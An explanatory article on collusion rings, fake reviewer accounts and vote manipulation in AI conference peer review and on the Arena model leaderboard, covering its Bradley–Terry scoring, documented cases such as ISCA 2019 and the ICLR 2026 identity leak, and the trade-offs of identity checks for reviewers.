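# Collusion, fake accounts and vote manipulation in peer review and AI leaderboards

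## How conferences and leaderboards turn many judgments into a ranking

At artificial intelligence conferences, researchers score one another's papers, and the scores largely determine which papers are accepted. On public leaderboards, volunteers compare answers from AI models without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes determine how the models rank. People can deliberately distort these judgments through collusion, fake accounts and vote manipulation. Reviewers have secretly agreed to favour one another's papers, and people have registered as reviewers under invented names. The evidence on dishonest leaderboard votes comes mainly from simulations.

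### From submission to decision

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, while researchers in most other sciences use journals. The largest conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each take place once a year. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 papers in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of them.

Authors upload an anonymous version of their paper to a submission website, often OpenReview, which many AI conferences use to run their reviewing. They pick subject areas for the paper and declare conflicts of interest, meaning people and institutions too close to them to review it fairly, such as recent co-authors and current employers. Reviewing is normally double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not see each other's names.

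The programme chairs, who run the reviewing that year, need thousands of reviewers and find most of them among the authors. Several large conferences require each group that submits a paper to supply a qualified author as a reviewer. This eases the shortage of reviewers, but it also means that many reviewers have their own papers in the same competition, judged by the same pool of people. Two authors who might each be assigned the other's paper could therefore trade favourable reviews.

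Reviewers then browse the titles and abstracts and bid on papers, rating how much they want to review each one on a scale that runs roughly from "eager" to "not willing". Bidding is meant to improve reviews, since people write better reviews of work they understand and care about. It also gives reviewers some influence over whether they are assigned a particular paper.

The conference combines the bids with how closely the paper's text resembles the reviewer's own publications and how much their subject areas overlap. This gives each pair of reviewer and paper an affinity score for how well they suit each other. Software then computes the assignment of reviewers to papers, usually by maximising total affinity within limits on each reviewer's workload. A typical paper gets three to five reviewers from a pool of thousands.

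Each reviewer writes an assessment, gives the paper an overall score, and states how confident they are in that score. The authors reply in writing. The reviewers read the reply and one another's reviews, discuss the paper, and may change their scores. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs all this and recommends acceptance or rejection. The programme chairs then decide the final list of accepted papers.

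Conferences do not use a fixed formula to turn scores into a decision, but the average matters a lot. With so few reviewers, one person can change the average substantially. If one of four reviewers gives a paper 9 out of 10 instead of an honest 5, the average rises by a full point, which is enough to change the outcome for many papers near the acceptance threshold. The same reviewer can then argue for the paper in the discussion, where the others have no way of knowing about a private arrangement.

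### From prompt to published rank

A leaderboard collects far more judgments than a conference does, and each one is much smaller. Arena, the largest public leaderboard on which people vote between two anonymous models, started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. It was previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that set out the design, explains that the site is open to everyone because a crowd, unlike a fixed test, constantly supplies fresh prompts that resemble what people really ask these systems.

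Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains to new users how a single comparison, called a battle, works on the site. The user types a prompt, two models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site then reveals both models' names. Any follow-up questions before the vote go to the same two models, and the site draws a new pair afterward. A user can also declare a tie or abstain, and Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, note that an abstention leaves the record unchanged.

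Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. The site also has a mode in which users pick the two models by name, but those votes do not count. Like double-blind reviewing at a conference, anonymity makes favouritism harder, because a voter with a favourite model has to recognise it from its answer alone.

Users do not choose which models appear in a battle. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says that publicly available models usually have equal chances of selection, but that new and leading ones get extra battles. At least one model in every battle is publicly available, and both are in at least a fifth of battles. The other battles can include an unreleased model under a code name. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before Arena lists it.

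The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. These models form about 91,000 possible pairs, so the average is only about 100 votes per pair. The votes are spread unevenly because many older models have left the site and were never compared with the newer ones.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

To get from millions of separate wins and losses to a single list, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each competitor one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the probability that a voter prefers A's answer is

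P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Dividing top and bottom by e^a turns this into 1 / (1 + e^(-(a - b))), which shows that only the difference between the two strengths matters. Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Adding the same constant to every strength changes nothing, so someone has to choose the zero point. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena did this by setting the displayed score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, to 1,114.

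The strengths can't be observed directly, so the software estimates them from the votes by maximum likelihood. Suppose A has won 58 of 100 matchups against B. For any gap between their strengths, the formula gives a probability for each result, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record. A gap of zero makes A's 58 wins somewhat unlikely, while a very large gap makes B's 42 wins very unlikely. The record is most probable at the gap that gives A exactly a 58% chance of winning each matchup, and that gap is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

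With hundreds of models, the software looks for the set of strengths that makes the full record of votes most probable. In the basic version of the statistical model, each AI model's predicted number of wins over the battles it fought equals the number it won. Two models that have never met still get comparable scores through the opponents they share. If every pair had met equally often, the ranking would be the same as ranking by total wins, and so the same as under the Borda count, a much older voting rule.

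The basic formula has no place for ties. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena therefore counts a tie as one win plus one loss, a clear win as two wins, and a clear loss as two losses. Arena also reweights battles so that a model does not gain or lose merely because the site shows it more often.

Before adopting Bradley–Terry, the site used online Elo, a method familiar from chess that updates only the two competitors in each game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. Under this rule, the final scores depend partly on the order of the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, announced the change in December 2023, when the site had collected about 130,000 votes on some 40 models. It cited more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals as the reasons.

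The chess scale survived the change. Leaderboards multiply the Bradley–Terry strengths by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and add a constant, which yields scores in the familiar range above 1,000. On that scale, a model that leads another by d points should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Gaps at the top of Arena are much smaller. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in March 2026 that the first-ranked model won about 58% of the time against the twentieth. Those odds, 1.38 to one, correspond to a lead of about 56 points (400 × log₁₀ 1.38).

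By November the gaps between neighbouring models at the top were even smaller. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, while the second-placed model had 1,520 and the fifteenth had 1,493. Only six points separated the fifth-placed model from the tenth.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected win rate | Where the gap occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | First over second, November 2026 |
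| 34 | 55% | First over fifteenth, November 2026 |
| 56 | 58% | First over twentieth, March 2026 |
| 400 | 91% | Odds of ten to one |

Each score is an estimate, so Arena prints a margin of error beside it. The margin gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. Arena, then called LMArena, released the code that computes the scores and intervals, along with some of the votes, so outsiders can rerun the calculation on those votes.

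Arena publishes each model's rank in two forms. The raw rank is the model's position when Arena sorts all models by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst position that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

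In a sample of rows from Arena, a Google model held first place with 1,564 points, plus or minus 25, from only 605 votes. Its lower limit was 1,539, while the next two models had upper limits of 1,557 and 1,540. Both could have been better than the leader, so its rank spread ran from 1 to 3. Another model in the same list had 14,330 votes and a margin of 6 points. Headlines and advertisements tend to quote the raw rank, which doesn't show this uncertainty.

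### Sybils, collusion, strategic voting and honest noise

A sybil is one of several false identities that the same person or group controls. John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, brought the term into computer security in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, taking it from the title of a book about a woman with multiple personalities. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share work and check one another. Such a network may store copies of a file on several machines for safety, but this fails if the machines all secretly belong to one owner. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can rule out sybils only under unrealistic assumptions. Conferences and leaderboards have a central organiser, but this helps only as far as the organiser checks who people are, which takes a lot of work when there are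 thousands of reviewers or millions of voters.

Collusion is an agreement between participants to support one another's interests. At conferences it usually takes the form of a collusion ring, a group of author-reviewers who arrange to review one another's papers favourably. Identity checks would not stop such a ring, because collusion does not require false identities.

Strategic voting means voting for the answer that helps a chosen competitor, regardless of which answer the voter prefers. One person can do this alone with a single account. For example, an employee might recognise the company's own model in a battle and vote for it whatever the quality of its answer, while a rival's employee might vote against it. A manipulator can also combine the methods, for instance by casting strategic votes from a hundred sybil accounts.

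All of this differs from honest noise, the disagreement and error that remain when everyone is sincere. There is a lot of this noise. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite decisions on 23% of them. On a leaderboard, if two equally good models are compared 100 times without ties, chance alone will produce a split of 58 to 42 or wider about 13% of the time. Arena's scores are steadier because they pool thousands to tens of thousands of comparisons per model, by Hays and colleagues' count, but the remaining error is still large compared with leads of a few points.

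Random errors raise some scores and lower others, so they partly cancel out as judgments accumulate. Four times as many votes roughly halve the typical error. Manipulated votes all push the same way, so collecting more of them makes the result worse. Conferences cannot rely on averaging to remove even honest error, because each paper gets only a handful of reviews. One strangely generous review therefore proves very little. Investigators need a pattern across many papers or votes, or direct evidence of an arrangement.

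Honest bias can also skew a ranking, and it is easy to mistake for manipulation in the data. If voters sincerely prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers, models that produce them will gain, and more votes will not correct this. Arena handles this with "style control", an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates the effect of such features separately from each AI model's strength.

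### What the participants stand to gain

Researchers' careers depend partly on papers at leading conferences, because hiring committees, doctoral programmes and funders all look at them. For a student, one acceptance can affect the next job. A reviewer who trades favours benefits personally and quickly, while strangers' papers lose their places, but risks expulsion and disgrace if the organisers find out.

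Model developers compete for customers and money. Min and colleagues describe the promotional benefits of a high Arena rank as substantial, and Hays and colleagues cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as a credible signal of quality. A developer that doesn't lead the whole table can still benefit by advertising first place among openly downloadable models or among cheap ones.

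Some of the laboratories that Arena ranks are also its customers. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other companies, and Constantin reported that by June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, a figure extrapolated from current usage. The chief executive acknowledged that this income depends on consumption and is not recurring. In October the financial news site HedgeCo.Net reported, in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), that investors had valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena and the laboratories therefore both have an interest at stake when they argue over the rules. This is not evidence of favouritism, and Arena has a strong reason to guard its reputation because it sells credible measurement.

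Prediction markets add a more direct motive. Polymarket and Kalshi, two sites where people trade on future events, have offered contracts on which company will have the top AI model on a given date, settled by Arena's leaderboard. A trader needs no connection to any AI lab, and a winning contract pays the same amount whether the top model leads by one point or fifty.

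## Documented collusion rings among reviewers

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who has helped organise several large conferences, published the best-known account of a collusion ring in June 2021. It appeared in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The ring operated at an AI and machine learning conference, which Littman did not name because he thought naming names could do more harm than good.

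Littman's account of the ring is second-hand, although he had inside knowledge of conference reviewing. The conference's programme chairs uncovered the ring and, he wrote, spent countless hours on the analysis. They had not made their evidence public, and Littman did not explain what first made them suspicious. He wrote only that he had no reason to doubt their conclusions.

### How Littman's ring worked

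The members submitted their papers and then secretly told one another the titles. With only a title, a member could find another member's anonymous paper among thousands of submissions.

Next, the members hid their conflicts of interest, which would have disqualified them from reviewing one another's papers. They then bid on those papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts, which gave a member a second chance to be assigned an ally's paper.

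Members who received an ally's paper reviewed it very favourably. Littman added that they might also have lobbied area chairs privately, where the other reviewers could not see it. Occasionally they sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose names they had discovered and whom they thought they could influence. Some changed their names on the conference website while reviewers were discussing the papers. Littman guessed that they did not want a reputation for supporting weak work.

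Honest researchers can leave some of the same traces, since two people in a small specialty will often bid on each other's papers and like what they read. Threats and temporary name changes are much harder to explain innocently, so they would be the strongest evidence if the chairs ever published their case. Littman did not say how large the ring was or how many of its papers were accepted, and he did not mention any punishment. He warned that without better investigative tools the community might never hold the colluders to account.

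Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* (2021), based on an interview with Littman, reported that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of these practices. After his own article appeared, many more researchers contacted him, some with stories from other parts of computer science. He had also heard allegations that reviewers of grant applications to US funding agencies colluded. None of these reports came with published evidence. Littman wanted conferences to suspend colluders but did not think universities should fire them, and compared them to students caught cheating in class.

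### The computer-architecture case

Littman wrote his article partly because of a death in computer architecture, the design of processors and memory. Huixiang Chen, a doctoral student at the University of Florida, died by suicide in June 2019. He was an author of a paper accepted at that year's International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA). WUFT's *University of Florida Places Professor On Leave Amid Investigation Into Student’s Suicide* (2021) reported that Chen left notes alleging that his adviser's professional connections had helped the paper get in despite its flaws. Friends said he had asked the adviser to withdraw it. The adviser denied the accusations about his conduct.

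ISCA was sponsored jointly by ACM and IEEE, an engineering society, and members of the field asked both to investigate that June. ACM staff and ethics committees investigated first and could not substantiate the rumours. The conference's two sponsoring groups, ACM's special interest group SIGARCH and its IEEE counterpart, also set up a committee to examine how reviewers had handled the paper.

According to ACM SIGARCH's *Information about the ISCA’19 investigation*, that committee consisted of two leading members of the ISCA 2019 programme committee and two senior researchers from outside it. None of the four had reviewed the paper. They interviewed programme committee members, and representatives of ACM and IEEE could ask their own questions. In *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*, Falsafi and Torrellas, the chairs of the two sponsoring groups, announced that the committee had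 found "no evidence of misconduct as part of the paper review process".

Half of the committee had helped to lead the process it was examining, though SIGARCH insisted that this was not a self-investigation because people from ACM and IEEE had taken part throughout. The committee's reliance on interviews was a more basic weakness. Interviews expose collusion only if a participant confesses or a witness comes forward, and the committee missed at least one witness.

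That inquiry ended in December 2019. A month later, an anonymous blogger posted confidential material from the conference, including details of submissions, reviewers' comments and authors' names. In its *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021), ACM called this the first verifiable evidence that someone had breached the double-blind process.

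ACM and IEEE then formed a new committee, screened its members for conflicts of interest, and brought in an outside law firm and forensic investigators. The investigators contacted about 75 members of the programme committee and interviewed roughly 20 people in depth. They reviewed hundreds of messages and social media posts and examined several devices that held evidence. The work took more than 800 hours between March and September 2020.

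The result was very different. ACM's Publications Board concluded unanimously that there was "clear and convincing evidence" of several violations:

- Several people had repeatedly shared the names of ISCA reviewers and the scores they gave. They had also colluded to support a submission by asking others to draft messages for the conference's review system.
- An ISCA author had coerced a co-author into going ahead with a paper, although the co-author had repeatedly questioned whether its results were correct.
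- People had breached reviewer confidentiality at two other architecture conferences, HPCA 2019 and ASPLOS 2017. The investigators came across this by accident.

The committee also saw signs of other wrongdoing and thought some people had not been fully candid, but it could not tie this evidence firmly enough to particular individuals. The penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban on publishing with ACM or reviewing for it, and included a paper retraction. Some of those punished appealed, and ACM's president upheld every decision.

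ACM did not name anyone it punished, so the public record connects the paper by Chen and his adviser to the case but does not show who received which penalty. WUFT reported that one of the two societies had already retracted the paper, having concluded that at least one author knew it contained erroneous or false results. The university put the adviser on paid leave a week after ACM's announcement, and he resigned in April. According to Times Higher Education's *Florida professor quits after graduate assistant's suicide* (2021), one university inquiry did not support allegations of disruptive and abusive conduct, while another affirmed concerns that he had destroyed documents.

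ACM found that people had leaked confidential information and orchestrated support for a submission. It did not describe a group of authors who reviewed one another's papers in return for favours, so its findings do not establish a collusion ring in the strict sense. Littman, too, wrote only of a "possible collusion ring".

Even so, this is the best-documented case of reviewer collusion in computing, and it shows that an inquiry can miss collusion. The first of two inquiries into the conference relied mainly on interviews and found nothing, while the second had leaked documents, forensic specialists and far more time.

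Changes to the review process began before the second inquiry had finished. On the first anniversary of Chen's death, ACM SIGARCH's executive committee wrote that ISCA and ASPLOS had stopped using bids to assign papers that year. HotCRP, a website that conferences use to manage reviewing, had started recording every download, which could provide evidence in future cases. The committee acknowledged allegations about other conferences in the field but rejected claims that all organisers were complicit in large-scale collusion.

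### The ICLR 2026 identity exposure

On 27 November 2025 the organisers of ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview let outsiders obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the bug about an hour later, but someone had already used it to copy the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, which ICLR put at 45% of the conference. The data soon circulated online, and the next morning the organisers found that one person had posted public comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers.

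The leak came during the discussion period, when reviewers could still change their scores, and authors who obtained the data could contact the people judging their work. The organisers immediately heard of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that third parties had harassed reviewers and offered bribes to several of them. Some reports suggested that people had known about the bug since 11 November, so the tampering could have begun more than two weeks before the leak became public.

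The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers but decided this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. Instead, they froze the discussion to prevent further pressure on reviewers. They restored every review and score to how it stood at the start of the discussion period, which removed any change that a bribe or threat might have produced. They also gave each paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked.

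All of this was in place within two days, but restoring the old scores also erased honest changes, such as those made by reviewers whom a good reply had convinced. The new area chairs had to read the exchanges and judge how the discussion would have ended.

In a later retrospective, ICLR's organisers reported that the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptances looked similar to that of previous years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is reassuring about the new area chairs as a group, but it is little evidence about any single one of the 13,763 papers that received a decision.

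The organisers wrote that they had investigated every reported case of collusion, threats or harassment. Many of the culprits came from outside the ICLR community. The organisers banned the offenders from within the community and rejected their papers, and OpenReview banned the person who had exploited the bug. The organisers did not publish how many people they punished for collusion or describe any individual case.

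The leak is well documented, but the evidence of collusion consists of the organisers' own statements. They said that people approached reviewers after learning their names. Unlike in Littman's ring, they did not report a group that had agreed beforehand to trade reviews. The attempts at collusion surfaced as soon as the names were out, which shows how much double-blind reviewing depends on secrecy.

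The bug also exposed names at other conferences that use OpenReview. ACL Rolling Review handles reviewing for several language technology conferences, and nearly all of its reviews were already final. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) described the effect on its reviewing as very minor compared with that on ICLR, and counted nine papers for which the bug had exposed a senior decision-maker. The organisers replaced these decision-makers as a precaution and stressed that they had no evidence that the papers' authors were behind the leak. ACL, the association that runs these conferences, threatened multi-year bans for anyone who used the leaked names.

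### Tougher penalties and a new report of bidding pacts

ICML made its penalties for 2026 unusually broad. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject all of an author's submissions for collusion. The programme chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, explained in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that these rejections can "cascade" from one offending paper to every other paper by any of its authors, including co-authors who knew nothing about the offence.

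The chairs wanted the heads of research groups to watch their members more closely. Under the rule, a professor with many submissions has a lot to lose from one student's secret deal. But the rule also makes a mistaken finding much more harmful, because it would punish innocent co-authors and, through them, people working on separate papers. Organisers who take that risk seriously will want strong proof before applying the rule.

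The most recent report of collusion comes from AAAI (2026), which runs another of the large annual AI conferences. In an August letter about its 2027 conference, AAAI said it had received "reports and supporting evidence" about discussions outside the conference website. The participants appeared to be coordinating their bids so that an author of paper A would review paper B and an author of paper B would review paper A. AAAI calls this loop a 2-cycle.

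This case resembles Littman's ring more closely than the other recent cases do, because it allegedly involved authors who planned to review one another. This was still only an allegation when AAAI wrote about it, and AAAI noted that such loops can also arise naturally. It referred the reports to its ethics process and, as a first step, announced a hard constraint on some of these mutual assignments.

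### How common are collusion rings?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many reviewers collude or how many papers benefit. The closest thing to an informed overview comes from a working group of the Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body, which spent months in 2023 questioning programme chairs, conference software providers, university investigators and funders. CRA (2023) reported that collusion rings had "become a much bigger issue in recent years". In *New CRA Report Addresses Growing Integrity Concerns in Computing Research*, the group's co-chairs, Aiken and Amato, called the subversion of peer review the most immediate and serious threat to research integrity in the field.

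These people had better access than almost anyone, so their agreement is some evidence. But they were summarising testimony and gave no rate. Conferences had also grown enormously, and organisers had learned from Littman's article what to look for, so the number of known cases could have risen without an increase in the share of dishonest reviewers.

Simulations can't show how common collusion rings are. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences in which, by default, 20% of the reviewers in each research area belonged to rings of five. They matched their model's acceptance rate and the disagreement between its reviewers to public statistics from real conferences, but they assumed the 20% figure. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) tests its methods on real conference data with artificial rings added, because raw review data are confidential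 and no dataset marks which reviewers colluded.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that a conference's overall statistics would not reveal the answer either. For every 1% of reviews that were collusive, about 4.4% of the list of accepted papers changed, but the correlation between papers' scores and their true quality barely moved. If real conferences behave similarly, a ring could take places from many authors while the review process as a whole still seemed to work well.

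The known cases are also an unusual sample. The ISCA findings followed an anonymous leak, and the approaches to ICLR reviewers became visible after a software failure. The ring Littman described came to light because programme chairs spent a great deal of time on it. Rings would have stayed hidden without a leak, a software failure or that much effort from the chairs, so the public cases give a minimum number of rings but can't be used to estimate the total.

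Confidentiality keeps offenders' names from the public even when organisers identify them. ACM's policies require secrecy during an investigation, and SIGARCH's leaders complained in 2020 that the same policies made accusers identify themselves. That is a lot to ask of a student whose next paper might be reviewed by the accused. The CRA group found that privacy laws usually prevent organisations from telling one another whom they have punished, so a reviewer banned by one society may be able to carry on at another. ICML now keeps a list of people who have broken its ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask.

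Legal risk probably adds to organisers' caution. Lawyers advised both ISCA inquiries. Organisers who publicly accuse someone of collusion on weak evidence could be sued, and they could end an innocent person's career.

Collusion is often hard to prove because one generous review is weak evidence, and evidence of the agreement behind it is usually in private messages that organisers have no power to demand. Conferences are more open about offences they can prove. In March 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reported that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because 398 reviewers had broken its rules on using AI. No conference has published comparable figures for collusion.

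Investigations as extensive as the second ISCA inquiry are not a realistic alternative. At 800 hours per suspicious paper, checking one in a hundred of the papers that ICLR decided on in 2026 would take about 110,000 hours, or some 55 years of full-time work. The CRA group concluded that large conferences must automate at least part of the search, which in practice means looking for statistical traces of collusion in bids, assignments and scores.

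## Fake reviewer accounts and identity checks

A researcher who controls a reviewer account in someone else's name can manipulate peer review without an accomplice, unlike members of a collusion ring, and may even review his or her own paper. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) reported in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* that OpenReview's staff had found 94 accounts with fake identities at several AI conferences. The staff investigated between February and April 2024 and again in April 2025. Some of the accounts belonged to supposed area chairs.

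### How the impostors got in

Many conferences recruit reviewers through open calls. ICLR's form for its 2026 conference asked volunteers for their position, affiliation, email address, number of ICLR papers, and links to their personal web page, OpenReview profile and Google Scholar profile. The programme chairs can check that the researcher described on such a form is qualified, but this doesn't show that the same researcher filled it in.

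The impostors signed up with a real researcher's name, affiliation and publications, but gave an email address they controlled. If a conference had no open sign-up form and recruited reviewers from profiles on a reviewing website, they created a profile there instead. A stolen identity is more useful than an invented one because the real researcher's publications convince the chairs that the reviewer is qualified. Once accepted as reviewers, the impostors tried to get their own papers assigned to the false account, for instance by bidding on them.

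Some researchers created several fake reviewer accounts to improve their chances. Others paired up to review each other's papers. Many conferences import the previous year's reviewer list, so an impostor who goes unnoticed once may be invited back every year.

OpenReview had tested all 94 email addresses by sending a link that the holder had to click. Of these addresses, 92 used domains run by reputable universities, and the other two used ".edu" domains of defunct institutions. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, which are extra addresses for an existing mailbox. In many of the cases, someone with access to a university's email had created an alias that resembled the name of another person there. Clicking the link proved only that the impostor could read mail sent to the alias. The alias also passed any check that it matched the claimed employer, because it was a real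 address at that university.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenReview's board, said that all 94 accounts were blocked before they could do "any real damage", according to Retraction Watch's *University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (2025). Shah and colleagues wrote that the investigation took a lot of staff time, but they did not reveal what first made the staff suspicious. They mention publishing bans and reports to employers as possible penalties, but not whether anyone received one. Everything public about these cases comes from OpenReview's staff and people close to it, and nobody outside that group has checked the evidence.

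Shah estimated that about one in 200 reviewer profiles could be fake, which would mean 100 accounts at a conference with 20,000 reviewers. He based this on his experience with AI conferences. The 94 cases cannot confirm the estimate, because the paper does not give the number of profiles that the staff examined, and the staff may have missed some impostors. A hundred fake accounts would be too few to distort a whole conference, but each could write one of the few reviews that a paper gets.

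Journals faced a simpler version of this fraud years earlier. Many ask authors to suggest reviewers, and dishonest authors gave the name of a real or invented expert with an email address that they or an accomplice controlled. An editor who trusted the suggestion then sent the paper to its own author or the accomplice for review. Shah and colleagues cite a 2014 article in *Nature* titled "The peer-review scam" and a 2016 article in a pharmacology journal whose title called such schemes "organised crime". AI conferences normally use software to assign reviewers, so an impostor has to be assigned the paper as well as sign up.

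### Institutional email addresses

*Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), a report by the international publishers' association STM, distinguishes knowing who a user is from knowing that the user is a genuine researcher. An email address at a university or company gives some evidence of both. Requiring one stops an impostor from using a free webmail account opened in a well-known researcher's name. It also gives the organisers an institution to contact if something goes wrong.

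The 94 accounts show how much this check can miss. Shah and colleagues want universities to watch for email aliases that resemble another person's name and to let outsiders verify who owns an address. This would deal directly with the weakness, but it requires action from thousands of institutions that do not run the conferences. Those institutions also have their own reason to act, because a false alias can be used for phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money.

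A stronger version replaces the emailed link with a login through the university's own website. The university can then keep a record of each login, which helps if someone later reports fraud. But many universities give accounts to people who are not active academics. They also often withhold the user's name for privacy, so the conference may learn only that the person has an account at the university. STM found this kind of login widespread in Europe and the United States but unavailable at many institutions elsewhere.

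A strict rule requiring institutional email addresses would exclude independent researchers and people whose institutions don't issue them. A retired scientist who still reviews papers complained about this in a comment on Retraction Watch's article. Many people with an institutional address prefer to use a personal one, often because they move between jobs. There is also no agreed list of trustworthy domains, so a small or new institution can look suspicious just because nobody has listed it yet.

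### ORCID and publication records

ORCID gives researchers a permanent identification number, which helps distinguish people with the same name. The number alone is weak proof of identity because ORCID does not verify who people are or prevent them from registering twice. An ORCID record is better evidence if it has "trust markers", which are entries, such as an affiliation or a publication, that an institution or publisher has confirmed.

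Shah and colleagues recommend linking reviewers to their earlier papers. A conference could check that a reviewer is using the same email address or OpenReview account used to submit those papers, or require an ORCID login and check that the ID matches the one on the publications. An impostor can copy a list of papers from a public web page, but would have to break into the real author's account to pass this test. Of the checks discussed here, this one is best suited to countering the method behind the 94 accounts.

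Checking a reviewer's identity against their earlier papers only works if those papers are reliably linked to their author, and computer science publishing does not yet use ORCID consistently enough for that. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of language technology papers, began to address this in early 2026, when Post (2026), in *New ORCID iD based author representation*, asked authors to create an ORCID number and link it to their OpenReview profile. The link was meant to match papers to the right authors, but it could also help expose someone who claims another person's work.

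Checking publication records does not stop a qualified researcher from misusing a second account. For example, someone might list a different employer on each of two profiles to hide a conflict of interest. Catching this requires searching for duplicate profiles, which Shah and colleagues recommend doing regularly. They also suggest looking closely at accounts created just before a deadline, and comparing internet addresses and browser characteristics that may reveal one person behind several accounts. These checks require no extra work from honest users, but they could also flag the many honest newcomers who register at the last minute.

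A publication requirement for reviewers mainly burdens newcomers. Being barred from reviewing is a small loss in itself, but it can also limit how many papers they may submit. For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author only one submission that has no author qualified to review. The rule is meant to control the reviewing workload, not to catch impostors, but it shows that a publication test can affect many people. ICLR found that about 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author among the reviewers or other programme committee members.

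ICLR acknowledged that the limit could also hurt established researchers from other fields whose publications are not on its list of accepted venues. It also warned that qualified reviewers might now sell or trade "gift authorships", which credit people on papers they did not contribute to. People have more reason to fake a publication record when it unlocks privileges, and software cannot distinguish a gift authorship from a real one.

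### Vouching by known researchers

Shah and colleagues propose that an established researcher vouch for anyone who has no record on a reviewing platform. Their example is arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. It required new authors from unverified institutions to get the support of someone who had already published there. Shah and colleagues add that consequences should spread through the network, so that a researcher who vouches for an impostor is also penalized.

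Vouching would stop an impostor who has no accomplice, and it would make it harder to create fake accounts in bulk. It would do much less against a collusion ring, whose members could vouch for one another's fake accounts. Extending the penalty for a fake account to whoever vouched for it might discourage the ring, but it would also make honest researchers hesitate to vouch for strangers.

People without contacts in the field are most likely to lose out, including many of the independent researchers whom an email rule already excludes. In *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, Tim Lloyd (2026) lists confirmation from trusted colleagues as a possible check but considers it too labour-intensive for large numbers of people. Lloyd runs a company that sells identity and access services and belongs to STM's working group on researcher identity.

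### Government identity documents

A passport check is the most direct way to establish that a person's name is real. Comparing the document with the user's face also makes a borrowed passport much less useful and makes it easy to spot anyone who tries to register twice with the same document. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, already requires a government document and a live selfie before anyone can submit a report to its managed programmes. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* attributes this requirement to a large number of poor reports from new and rotating accounts.

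A passport does not show expertise, and two researchers can have the same name, so the conference would still have to match the passport holder to the publications in the profile. A passport check would not stop collusion rings, but it would make their members easier to punish, which is partly why STM values verified identity.

STM expects intrusive checks to deter many researchers, and some honest people lack the necessary documents or would not want to hand them over. Conferences are already short of reviewers. Shah and colleagues considered an internationally recognised online proof of identity "practically unfeasible" for conferences, which often have only a few days to assign reviewers to thousands of papers.

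Storing the documents would create another risk, because a bug like the one that ICLR reported in OpenReview could leak passport scans and expose reviewers to identity theft outside academia too. A conference could reduce this risk by paying a specialist company to check the documents and report only the result, but it would then have to trust that company with them.

STM's draft framework, released in March 2025, treats identity documents as one option among several. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) lists a passport or driving licence alongside institutional email and ORCID, and Retraction Watch described passport validation as the fallback for people who cannot verify their identity in other ways. A document check could then admit an honest independent researcher whom a strict institutional-email rule would exclude.

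### What OpenReview and the conferences require in 2026

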